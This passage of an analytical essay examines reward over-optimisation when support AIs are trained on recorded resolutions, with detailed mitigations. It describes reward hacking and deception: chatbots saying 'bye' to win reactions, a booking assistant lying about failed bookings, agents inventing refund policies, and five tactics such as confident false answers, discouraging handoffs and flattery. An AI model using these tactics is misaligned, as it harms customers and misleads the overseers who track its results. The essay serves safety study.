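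The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a resolution model by its AUC on old logs alone, because accuracy on an old policy's answers doesn't determine how the model will score the answers a new policy learns to write.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

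The usual defence against over-optimisation is a KL penalty in the training objective. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty acted like stopping training early. A policy trained with it ended at a lower KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same divergence. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A small example shows why. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers end with "Hope that helps!", and that the phrase adds 0.02 to predicted resolution and nothing to recorded resolution. In the policy that maximises the penalised objective, an extra reward of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. The phrase's share rises to 23% with $\beta=0.1$ and to 65% with $\beta=0.01$. A useful sentence that added 0.02 to both predicted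 and recorded resolution would spread by the same amount from the same starting share.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in some cases the KL penalty doesn't limit the damage. The paper models the reward as true utility plus an error and examines how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

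Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed. The starting model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. A new policy gives such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 1 to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.013. If the chance were $e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 0.99. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can also exploit rarer and larger errors for an ever smaller penalty. It stays almost identical to the starting model, and its true utility hardly improves.

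In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recommends a stricter penalty, chi-squared divergence, which would be about 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example.

A resolution model whose output is a probability avoids this extreme case, because no error can exceed 1. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.01 allows a rise of at most about 7 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is no constraint because the reward can't rise by more than 1 anyway. If engineers instead use the model's raw score, the log-odds, as the reward, errors are no longer bounded. Raising a prediction from 0.999 to 0.999999 barely changes the probability but doubles the log-odds, from 6.9 to 13.8.

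Heavy tails may not be the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty provably makes true utility rise without limit. Real policies get worse under optimisation, so the errors may depend on answer quality. For example, a proxy could be exact for very good and very bad answers but erratic for mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre answers with lucky errors, and selecting for even higher scores would stop finding better answers. The same could happen in customer support if a resolution model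 recognised correct fixes and obvious nonsense but was unsure about plausible generic advice.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

In the closest published test of the whole method, Han and colleagues used their model of Love reactions as a reward for training Meta's chatbot, then tried the resulting policies on live users. They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, though this is only a correlation.

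The policy was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their own sets of prompts. The team trained three policies that differed only in the weight on predicted Love, then randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each policy.

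| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted Love | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in predicted Love | | +18% | +33% |
| Change in live Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Live reactions rose less than predicted for both policies, which could mean that some of the predicted gain came from the predictor's errors, but the experiment can't establish this. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for the live increase work out to roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate policy and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one, and both include the predicted gain. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although many came from the same user.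 The predictions also come from a fixed set of prompts, which may differ from what users asked during the test.

The predicted score tracked real reactions fairly well, but the conversations showed reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. The aggressive policy learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and it answered one user's gibberish with "Bye!" several times in a row. One of the policies trained on Love responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

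Farewells can't explain most of the gain, however. If messages with "bye" still drew reactions at twice the usual rate, the additional farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. A general change of tone probably mattered more. The trained policies were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual conversation. Length hardly changed because the predictor's scores correlated only weakly with it (0.10), which the team had checked before training.

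Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only for the aggressive policy, but the moderate one seems to show some too, since its use of "bye" nearly tripled and its follow-up questions halved. The helpfulness score also fell, by about 5% for the moderate policy and 16% for the aggressive one, a decline that Love reactions didn't reflect. That score comes from another reward model, so it is also a proxy, but the team took the decline seriously and preferred the moderate policy.

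A support desk differs from this chat assistant in ways that could make this problem better or worse. It has many more labels. Meta's training set contained 100,000 Love reactions, while Fin resolves 2 million queries a week, according to VentureBeat. Support answers also involve facts that a company can often check, such as whether a payment arrived, so a resolution model given those records can judge more than tone. Fin's average resolution rate of 76% can rise by at most 24 points, while a rate that starts at 0.1% can rise many times over.

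On the other hand, Love was a minor part of Meta's reward, with a weight of at most 0.3 compared with a combined 1.0 for helpfulness and safety. Resolution is much closer to the whole purpose of a support AI. Ribeiro calls it Fin's guiding metric, and it also determines revenue. Habitually ending conversations early would be an obvious nuisance in a companion AI, but in a support AI it could be mistaken for efficiency, and some rules for recording resolutions would count it as success.

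### Surface features a resolution model may overrate

No published study has measured which features of an answer inflate the scores of a resolution model. Researchers have measured this for reward models trained on people's preferences, and the results suggest which features to check in resolution models.

Length is the best-known example, though some reward models score long answers too high and others score them too low. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could tell right from wrong solutions to school maths problems. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but usually picked the correct one after the researchers padded it from about 170 words to 480. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove this bias, had learned to penalise length instead and did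 worse when the correct solution was long.

Reward models also give hedged answers lower scores. All five in that study scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Emphatic wording therefore lowered the score too, though less than hedging did. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when an answer came with a numerical confidence rating, reward models gave it a higher score if the rating was higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

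Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time and wordier answers 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed over 50% of the time. Vague answers make many broad claims that are hard to fault. Rewarding them is worrying in customer support, where a model can answer almost any question with "check your settings and try again."

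In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Policies readily exploited this preference because changing the format is easier than improving the content. *SteerRM* (2026) also identifies politeness as a misleading cue, and cites a benchmark on which many reward models performed close to chance once style no longer indicated the better answer.

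The table marks what researchers have documented in other reward models. The last column is conjecture throughout.

| Feature | Evidence from other reward models | How it might mislead a resolution model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Documented, in both directions | Long answers look thorough, or short ones look easy |
| Confident tone | Documented, mainly as a penalty on hedging | "This will fix it" scores above an honest "this may fix it" |
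| Numbered steps | Documented for lists in general | Steps look like a fix even when they are for the wrong product |
| Closing phrases | Documented for Love reactions | "Glad I could help" resembles the end of a resolved chat |
| Vague or technical wording | Documented | Generic advice is hard to fault from the text alone |
| Links | Documented as a format preference | A link to a help article looks like evidence |
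| Promised deadlines | Conjecture | "Within 24 hours" resembles cases that staff had already fixed |

Correcting a reward model's biases one at a time may not work. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the features overlap, so a model that can no longer favour length is likely to favour agreement with the user or expressed confidence more. Rubric-based training doesn't avoid the problem either. The paper cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

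Some of these features also help customers. Someone resetting a router probably does better with numbered steps than with a paragraph, and a resolution model that scores steps highly for such questions has learned a real pattern. The problem starts when the model also rewards numbered steps in replies to a customer asking why a refund is late. The customer then gets a list of steps that doesn't say when the refund will arrive.

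## How recorded resolutions can rise while problems stay unsolved

Suppose engineers fixed every error described so far, so that the resolution model correctly predicted the probability of a recorded resolution for every answer, however unusual. Even with a prediction gap of zero, the policy would still learn to write whatever leads the company to record a resolution. Solving the customer's problem does that, but so does anything else that makes the customer say the problem is solved or leave without asking for a person.

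Suppose a company logs 70 of 100 conversations as resolved, but the AI solved only 55 of the issues, all of them among those 70. Then 15 customers have an unsolved problem and a resolved record, and the company can see the other 30 failures. For each of those 30, the policy gains one recorded resolution if it solves the problem or if the customer leaves quietly with the problem unsolved. Solving one of the 15 hidden problems gains nothing, because the record already shows a success. Training will therefore favour whichever behaviour raises the count more reliably among the answers the policy samples. When a problem is hard, solving it is often less reliable than getting the customer to leave quietly.

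A live A/B test that measures only recorded resolutions will show a gain when they rise, whether or not more issues are solved. If a new policy raises recorded resolutions from 70 to 78 per 100 issues while solved issues fall from 55 to 52, the test shows an eight-point gain. A bigger test would narrow the confidence interval around that gain, but it wouldn't reveal the drop in solved issues.

Han and colleagues came fairly close to having such a predictor. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, average predicted Love had a correlation of 0.95 with live Love reactions, and the team suggests using the prediction to block releases that would lower the rate of these reactions. They add that a company should combine it with separate checks of helpfulness and factuality. That advice is more important than the correlation, which shows that predicted reactions match real ones but not that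 the answers deserved them.

### Five routes to a resolved record

The simplest way to get a resolution recorded without solving the problem is to give a confident false answer. Suppose a customer asks why her refund hasn't arrived, and the AI replies that the company sent it this morning and that banks can take ten working days. She writes "Great, thanks", and the company logs a confirmed resolution, but nobody has sent the refund. Because of the long deadline, she has no reason to write again for two weeks. By then Fin's 24-hour window, the 48-hour window for repeat contact and Zendesk's 72-hour window have all passed, so the false answer can satisfy all three rules. Fin would remove the resolution if she came back to the same conversation, but engineers may already have trained the next model on it. Anyone who checked the payment records could see the same day that the answer was false.

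An answer can also discourage customers from asking for a person. A man with a blocked card asks whether he can try anything else or needs to speak to someone. The AI tells him that agents see the same information it does, that the wait is about two days, and that most people fix this by reinstalling the app. He closes the chat and phones the next morning. Because he never explicitly asked for a handoff, Fin's rule can record an assumed resolution, and any rule that counts chats closed without a human agent as successes will count this one. Matching chats to phone records would reveal the failure. The company could also show a permanent "talk to a person" button to a random half of its customers. If this turned many assumed resolutions into handoffs, it would show that customers' silence had not meant they were satisfied.

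Some customers give up because they are tired. Suppose a woman's router keeps dropping its connection, and the AI sends her eight steps. She follows them and reports that nothing has changed. The AI apologises and sends eight more, two of which she has already tried. After the fourth round she stops replying, and 24 hours after the last answer, Fin's rule counts the conversation as an assumed resolution. If she also gives up on the company, she never appears as a repeat contact, though cancellations and returned routers would show the problem later. A language model that reads the whole transcript, as Zendesk's does, has a good chance of catching the failure immediately, because she wrote that the steps hadn't worked.

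An AI can use flattery to get a customer to confirm that his problem is solved. For example, a customer asks whether he can cancel his plan without a fee. The AI praises him for reading his contract so carefully, tells him that many plans allow free cancellation, and asks, "Does that help?" He answers "Yes, thank you!" and perhaps leaves a top rating. This counts as a confirmed resolution, but his plan charges a fee. He will see it on his next invoice, so a survey sent after the invoice would get a different answer from one sent after the chat.

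*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how much people like sycophantic answers when they ask for advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, sycophancy raised ratings of the answer's quality by 0.63 points and willingness to use the AI again by 0.82. It also raised participants' conviction that they had been in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. The effect on support ratings is probably smaller, because someone with a faulty router has less need for validation.

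Finally, recorded resolutions can rise when the AI answers a narrower question than the customer asked. Suppose a customer writes that the company took June's payment twice and that she wants the second one back. The AI correctly explains where to find her June invoice and asks whether she can see it. She finds it and says yes. A feedback classifier that uses only the AI's last turn and her reply, as Fin's does, may well label the reply as positive because her original request isn't part of its input. A check for invented facts would also miss the problem, since everything the AI wrote is true. To catch it, the company would have to look at her account, where the second charge remains, or have someone compare her first message with what she received.

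### A booking assistant that learned to hide errors

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports the classic experiment on these behaviours. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, a second language model rated its replies as a user might, and a training algorithm made replies like the highest-rated ones more likely and those like the lowest-rated less likely.

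One of their four settings is close to customer support. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it had largely stopped doing so. Often it lied that the booking had succeeded. In other conditions it didn't lie outright about the booking, but tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

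The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filter, the assistant in the booking setting stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. This finding should worry a support company most, because penalising false statements while leaving the rest of the reward unchanged can move the policy from the first of the five routes to the last.

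Another experiment tested whether the model would single out susceptible people among users seeking advice about problems such as gambling or drinking. Only some users rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. In the 2% case, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but did little to stop the behaviour.

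Customers also reveal a lot about themselves in their first message, such as whether they know the product or can quote the terms of service. If a support policy identified the 2% of customers who would accept a useless answer and turned all of their failures into recorded resolutions, the overall rate could rise by up to 2 points. That is about the size of the lead Intercom reported for Apex 1.0 over general-purpose models. Nothing suggests that Apex gained its lead this way, but an improvement large enough for a company to announce could come entirely from a small group of customers.

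The experiment has two large limitations. All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to dislike hearing about errors. In the booking setting, the tool also failed every time, so the assistant could never earn a high rating by making the booking. The results therefore show that training quickly makes an assistant less honest when honest answers get lower ratings, but not how often honest answers get lower ratings in customer support, where most questions have a true answer that also pleases the customer.

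### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests.

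The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers from before and after the model's training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. In all three set-ups, people approved more of the answers from after training, although correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
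|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns correspond to $\alpha$ in the discussion of label errors, and training raised $\alpha$ by 18 to 24 points. The trained models cited invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong options, and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. In one example, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so laziness doesn't explain the judges' errors.

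Part of the study's evidence that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reran one of the study's three set-ups. They found that the reward model for the question task never saw the passage the questions were about. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Neither model could learn what was true, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

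Training on the full passage, with a newer base model and some smaller changes, raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When the truncation was put back and the newer model kept, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so truncation alone doesn't explain the original result. The replication didn't include human judges or a rerun of the programming task, which had milder truncation. It reports that the first author of the original paper regarded the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators don't see everything either.

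For ordinary training with paid annotators, the critics are probably right that the published effects are too large. Conditions are less favourable at a support desk, because customers can't see the payment system or the internal policy. A resolution model trained without the customer's records can't see them either, so it is in much the same position as a judge who never saw the passage. Carroll was also one of the booking experiment's two lead authors, and the critique explicitly excludes training on users' feedback from its doubts. The critique's most encouraging result also applies to support desks: when the policy and the reward model both had the evidence, giving correct answers was the easiest way to score well. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that models they trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

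### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that exposed hundreds of millions of people to a version of this failure. Users immediately complained that the model flattered them excessively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings signal and these other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are blunter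 in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI had tested several candidate models on small groups of users, and one clearly did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day. Staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release. It had to choose between good user results and a vague objection, and it released the model.

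This episode involved a chat assistant, not a support desk, so it isn't direct evidence about recorded resolutions. It does show that a worse model can pass a randomised test with real users if the test measures only what users like at the time. The public noticed the sudden jump in sycophancy within two days, which is somewhat reassuring. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, by the chief executive's later account. People had not noticed the gradual increase leading up to that version, which caused no similar outcry when it came out.

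Later data suggest that approval and harm can also go together in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them. The problem was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and was rarer in technical ones, so flattery may be the least important of the five routes for a company whose support questions are mostly technical.

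### Current models with a reason to deny a refund

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie to customers. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases in eight areas, such as airline refunds, security deposits and subscription cancellation. In 64 of them, the rules entitle the customer to what they ask for. The researchers first ask the model, with no customer present, whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. The model then talks to a simulated customer under a private instruction that gives it a business reason to avoid the remedy but doesn't mention lying. The researchers score the conversation only if the model answered the first question correctly, which separates lying from not knowing, at least for statements about the entitlement itself.

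Of the 18 models, GPT-5.5 never made a false claim under this pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in over half of cases. The average was about 24%. Most lies outside debt collection involved an invented policy. In one refund case, Llama-3.1-8B made up a store-credit rule for customers who were closing their accounts. A customer who believed it would take the credit and might never learn that the money should have gone back to their card. They would not contact support again, and might even give a positive survey response. To catch the error, the company would have to compare the answer with its own policy.

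Simulated customers caught fewer lies when they began with high trust. They detected 32% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, compared with 72% when they began with low trust. The models lied to both groups about equally often. Real customers may differ, but if trust affects them at all similarly, a support AI with a good reputation would get away with more false answers than one that customers already suspect.

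These tests put heavy pressure on the model. In the refund cases, it had an instruction to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". A reward for recorded resolutions contains no such instruction and works more slowly, by changing the model's weights. The more relevant question is therefore whether training with a business-friendly reward makes a model lie more.

The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in about half of cases before any training. They used several training methods and rewarded the model either for reaching the outcome the company preferred or for lying. The estimated changes in the lie rate ranged from zero to 8 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. Rewarding the outcome the customer was entitled to cut the rate from 51% to 40% with one method. These results are evidence against the idea that any commercial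 reward quickly teaches a model to lie, but the evidence is weak. The GRPO run lasted only 50 steps, compared with about 10,000 in Meta's training, and only 10% of the untrained model's conversations reached the outcome the company preferred, which left few examples to reinforce.

### What customers and clients would notice

Recorded resolutions still follow solved problems closely when customers can quickly tell whether a fix worked, as they often can. If the AI claims to have reset a password and the customer still can't log in, they will write back within a minute. Under Fin's rule, the conversation then doesn't count as resolved, so the policy gets no reward for the false answer. Customers are less able to catch errors in time when the result takes longer than the recording window, as with a refund, and they can't catch them at all when they have no way to check the answer. Someone who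 doesn't know the refund rules, for example, can't tell a correct refusal from an invented one. A company could therefore sort its issues by how soon a customer would discover a wrong answer, and trust the recorded rate much more for logins than for refunds.

A vendor's clients provide another check, because they can read the conversations and switch vendors. The theme-park photo supplier on Intercom's forum read its conversations and counted 9 failures among 16 recorded resolutions. In bosbeest's thread about that audit, the supplier also wrote that the errors made Fin's reporting tools unusable, so an inflated rate can damage a client's goodwill toward the vendor even if the client doesn't dispute the bill.

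How strongly this restrains a vendor depends on how many clients check. Suppose a client has 10,000 conversations a month and the vendor records 76% of them as resolved. At $0.99 each, the vendor earns $7,524. If training raises the recorded rate to 81% without solving any more issues, the vendor earns another $495. Across many such clients, the vendor earns less overall only if more than about 6% of them leave as a result (ignoring the cost of running the service). A blatant failure could easily drive away that many, but an increase of this size spread over thousands of conversations might not drive away any. The recorded rate can rise this way without anyone at the vendor intending it, if engineers train on the number the company bills for and release the version that scores higher.

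Clients' interests can also differ from their customers'. A shop that loses buyers after bad support has a strong reason to investigate silent failures. Clients are least vigilant when their customers can't easily leave, as with a landlord or an insurer. Such a business may be content with an AI that closes conversations cheaply, and may even save money when people give up on a claim.

Per-resolution pricing still compares well with some alternatives. A vendor paid by the message would earn more each time it replied to the woman with the router, and one paid a flat fee would have little direct reason to solve anything. Under Fin's rule, the vendor at least earns nothing when a customer insists on talking to a person. A vendor that charged only for confirmed resolutions would also earn nothing when a customer stopped replying, although it would have more reason to press customers for a "yes".

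Published results from live systems also support the counter-case. Apex 2.0 increased confirmed resolutions while hallucinating less. Fin reports that a newer model, which handles multi-step procedures, had 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 5. Fin also uses a separate model to decide when to hand a conversation to a person, which should make it harder for the answer model to obstruct handoffs. At T-Tech, the reinforcement-trained agent made fewer critical errors with real customers than the supervised one. If recorded resolutions were rising mainly because of confident false answers, these error rates should have gone up.

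That is good evidence against the first route but much weaker evidence against the other four, because an AI can wear a customer down or answer a narrower question without inventing anything. The filtered booking assistant stopped making false claims about bookings but still didn't acknowledge the error. A support policy that changed in the same way would produce more recorded resolutions and fewer hallucinations, and so would a policy that had really improved. To distinguish the two, we would need to know how many of Fin's additional confirmed resolutions were solved issues, which Fin did not report in its announcement.

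## Limits placed on the policy during training

Before a new policy answers real customers, engineers can build safeguards into its training. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, stop training early, make the resolution model harder to exploit, penalize side effects, or use the company's records instead of the model's predictions. Most of these safeguards only narrow the gap between predicted and recorded resolutions. They don't stop a policy from earning recorded resolutions without solving the customer's issue, because the model's high predictions for that policy are correct.

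### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty is the easiest safeguard to apply because it needs no new data. If the starting model also wrote the logged answers, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer that the resolution model has learned to score. But if a company switches to a new base model, the policy's answers already differ from the logged ones when training starts, and penalizing divergence from the new model won't bring them closer.

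The weight of the penalty is hard to choose. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with small open models. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and at that weight they lost a good part of the improvement.

Early stopping lets the policy change more freely. Engineers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every hundred steps or so. They score each checkpoint on a measure that was not used in training and keep the one with the best score.

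The quickest such measure is to score the policy's replies with a second resolution model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a policy against one reward model may not improve its score from another model trained on the same data. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, engineers have an early warning that the policy may be exploiting the first model's mistakes. A rise in both scores is less informative, because two models trained on the same labels can share mistakes.

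Outcomes from a small live trial are better evidence, but they are noisy. Suppose a company tries each of ten checkpoints on 1,000 conversations, and all ten have a true recorded resolution rate of 70%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the best checkpoint will look about 2.2 points better than the average by luck. The company should test that checkpoint again on fresh conversations. It doesn't need to find the exact peak of the over-optimisation curve, since the curve is fairly flat there.

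Early stopping can also address the recording gap if the company tracks whether issues are actually solved. Experts could check a sample of accounts during training, and the company could stop when they find that fewer issues are being solved. Recorded resolution can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising while customers quietly give up. The saved checkpoint will still have some of the bad behaviour, because training produces good and bad changes together. An average over all issues can also hide the problem if training has gone too far on refunds while answers about logins are still improving.

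### Several predictors instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of models that score the same answer. If $k$ resolution models give predictions $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_k$ with mean $\bar p$, engineers can combine them into one reward in the three ways that Coste and colleagues tested:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\bar p,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i \hat p_i,\qquad r_{\text{dis}}=\bar p-\gamma\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2$$

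The mean smooths out individual errors, but a policy can still exploit one member that badly overrates an answer. The minimum excludes that member's score. The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, weighted by $\gamma$.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the data. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement between its models avoided over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, but using the mean score did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the ensembles still needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation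 completely, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single model needed.

Randomly flipped labels are a favourable case, however, because they don't push every member in the same direction. Support labels often do, for example when companies log a polite "thanks" for a false answer as a success. Suppose a customer asks about a late refund and five resolution models score three possible answers:

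| Answer | Predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 2 × variance | Chance the issue is solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true status and how to speed it up | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Links to a help article, which one model overrates | 0.64, 0.65, 0.65, 0.66, 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Falsely says the refund went out this morning | 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | Near 0 |

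The mean ranks the second answer above the first, and the other two methods correct this. But all three give the false answer the highest reward by a wide margin.

To see why, write each prediction as $\hat p_i=p+b+e_i$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer solves the issue, $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. Then

$$\bar p=p+b+\bar e,\qquad \hat p_i-\bar p=e_i-\bar e$$

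Adding members brings $\bar e$ closer to zero but leaves $b$ in the mean. The disagreement penalty can't help, because $b$ cancels out of it. The minimum helps only if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. If the company's labels are wrong in the same way for every member, every member may overrate it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit in practice. Their ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even in the more varied ensembles because all the members made similar errors. A support company could get some of that variety cheaply by building its members from different open models, though all the members would still learn from the same recorded resolutions.

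The right penalty strength depends on the scale of the reward model's output. Coste and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma=0.5$, but their reward models output raw scores, which vary much more than probabilities. In the refund example, which uses probabilities, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would leave the overrated second answer slightly ahead of the first. Reversing the order would take a $\gamma$ above about 0.7.

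GRPO can cancel a penalty for disagreement among an ensemble of resolution models. If the models disagree about a whole query, say because it concerns a new product, every answer in the group may get roughly the same penalty. Subtracting the group's mean reward then removes the penalty, and the policy still trains on the unreliable scores. Engineers would have to skip such queries or give them less weight.

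Running an ensemble of large models takes more memory and computation than running one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save resources. The ensemble members can share one network with several output layers, or each can have its own small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. In the work it reviews, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Averaging the weights of several models into one takes even less computation to run, but it leaves no disagreement between models to measure.

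### Retraining the predictor

A resolution model is most likely to misjudge answers unlike those in its logs, so engineers can add the new policy's answers to the logs. They screen a checkpoint of the policy for dangerous mistakes, give it a small share of live traffic, wait for the outcomes, retrain the resolution model on them and continue training the policy. If a company has 100,000 conversations a week and sends 5% of them to the checkpoint, it gets 5,000 new labels a week. If engineers wait 48 hours to see whether customers contact support again, each round takes days, but the policy can train on thousands of the resolution model's predictions between rounds.

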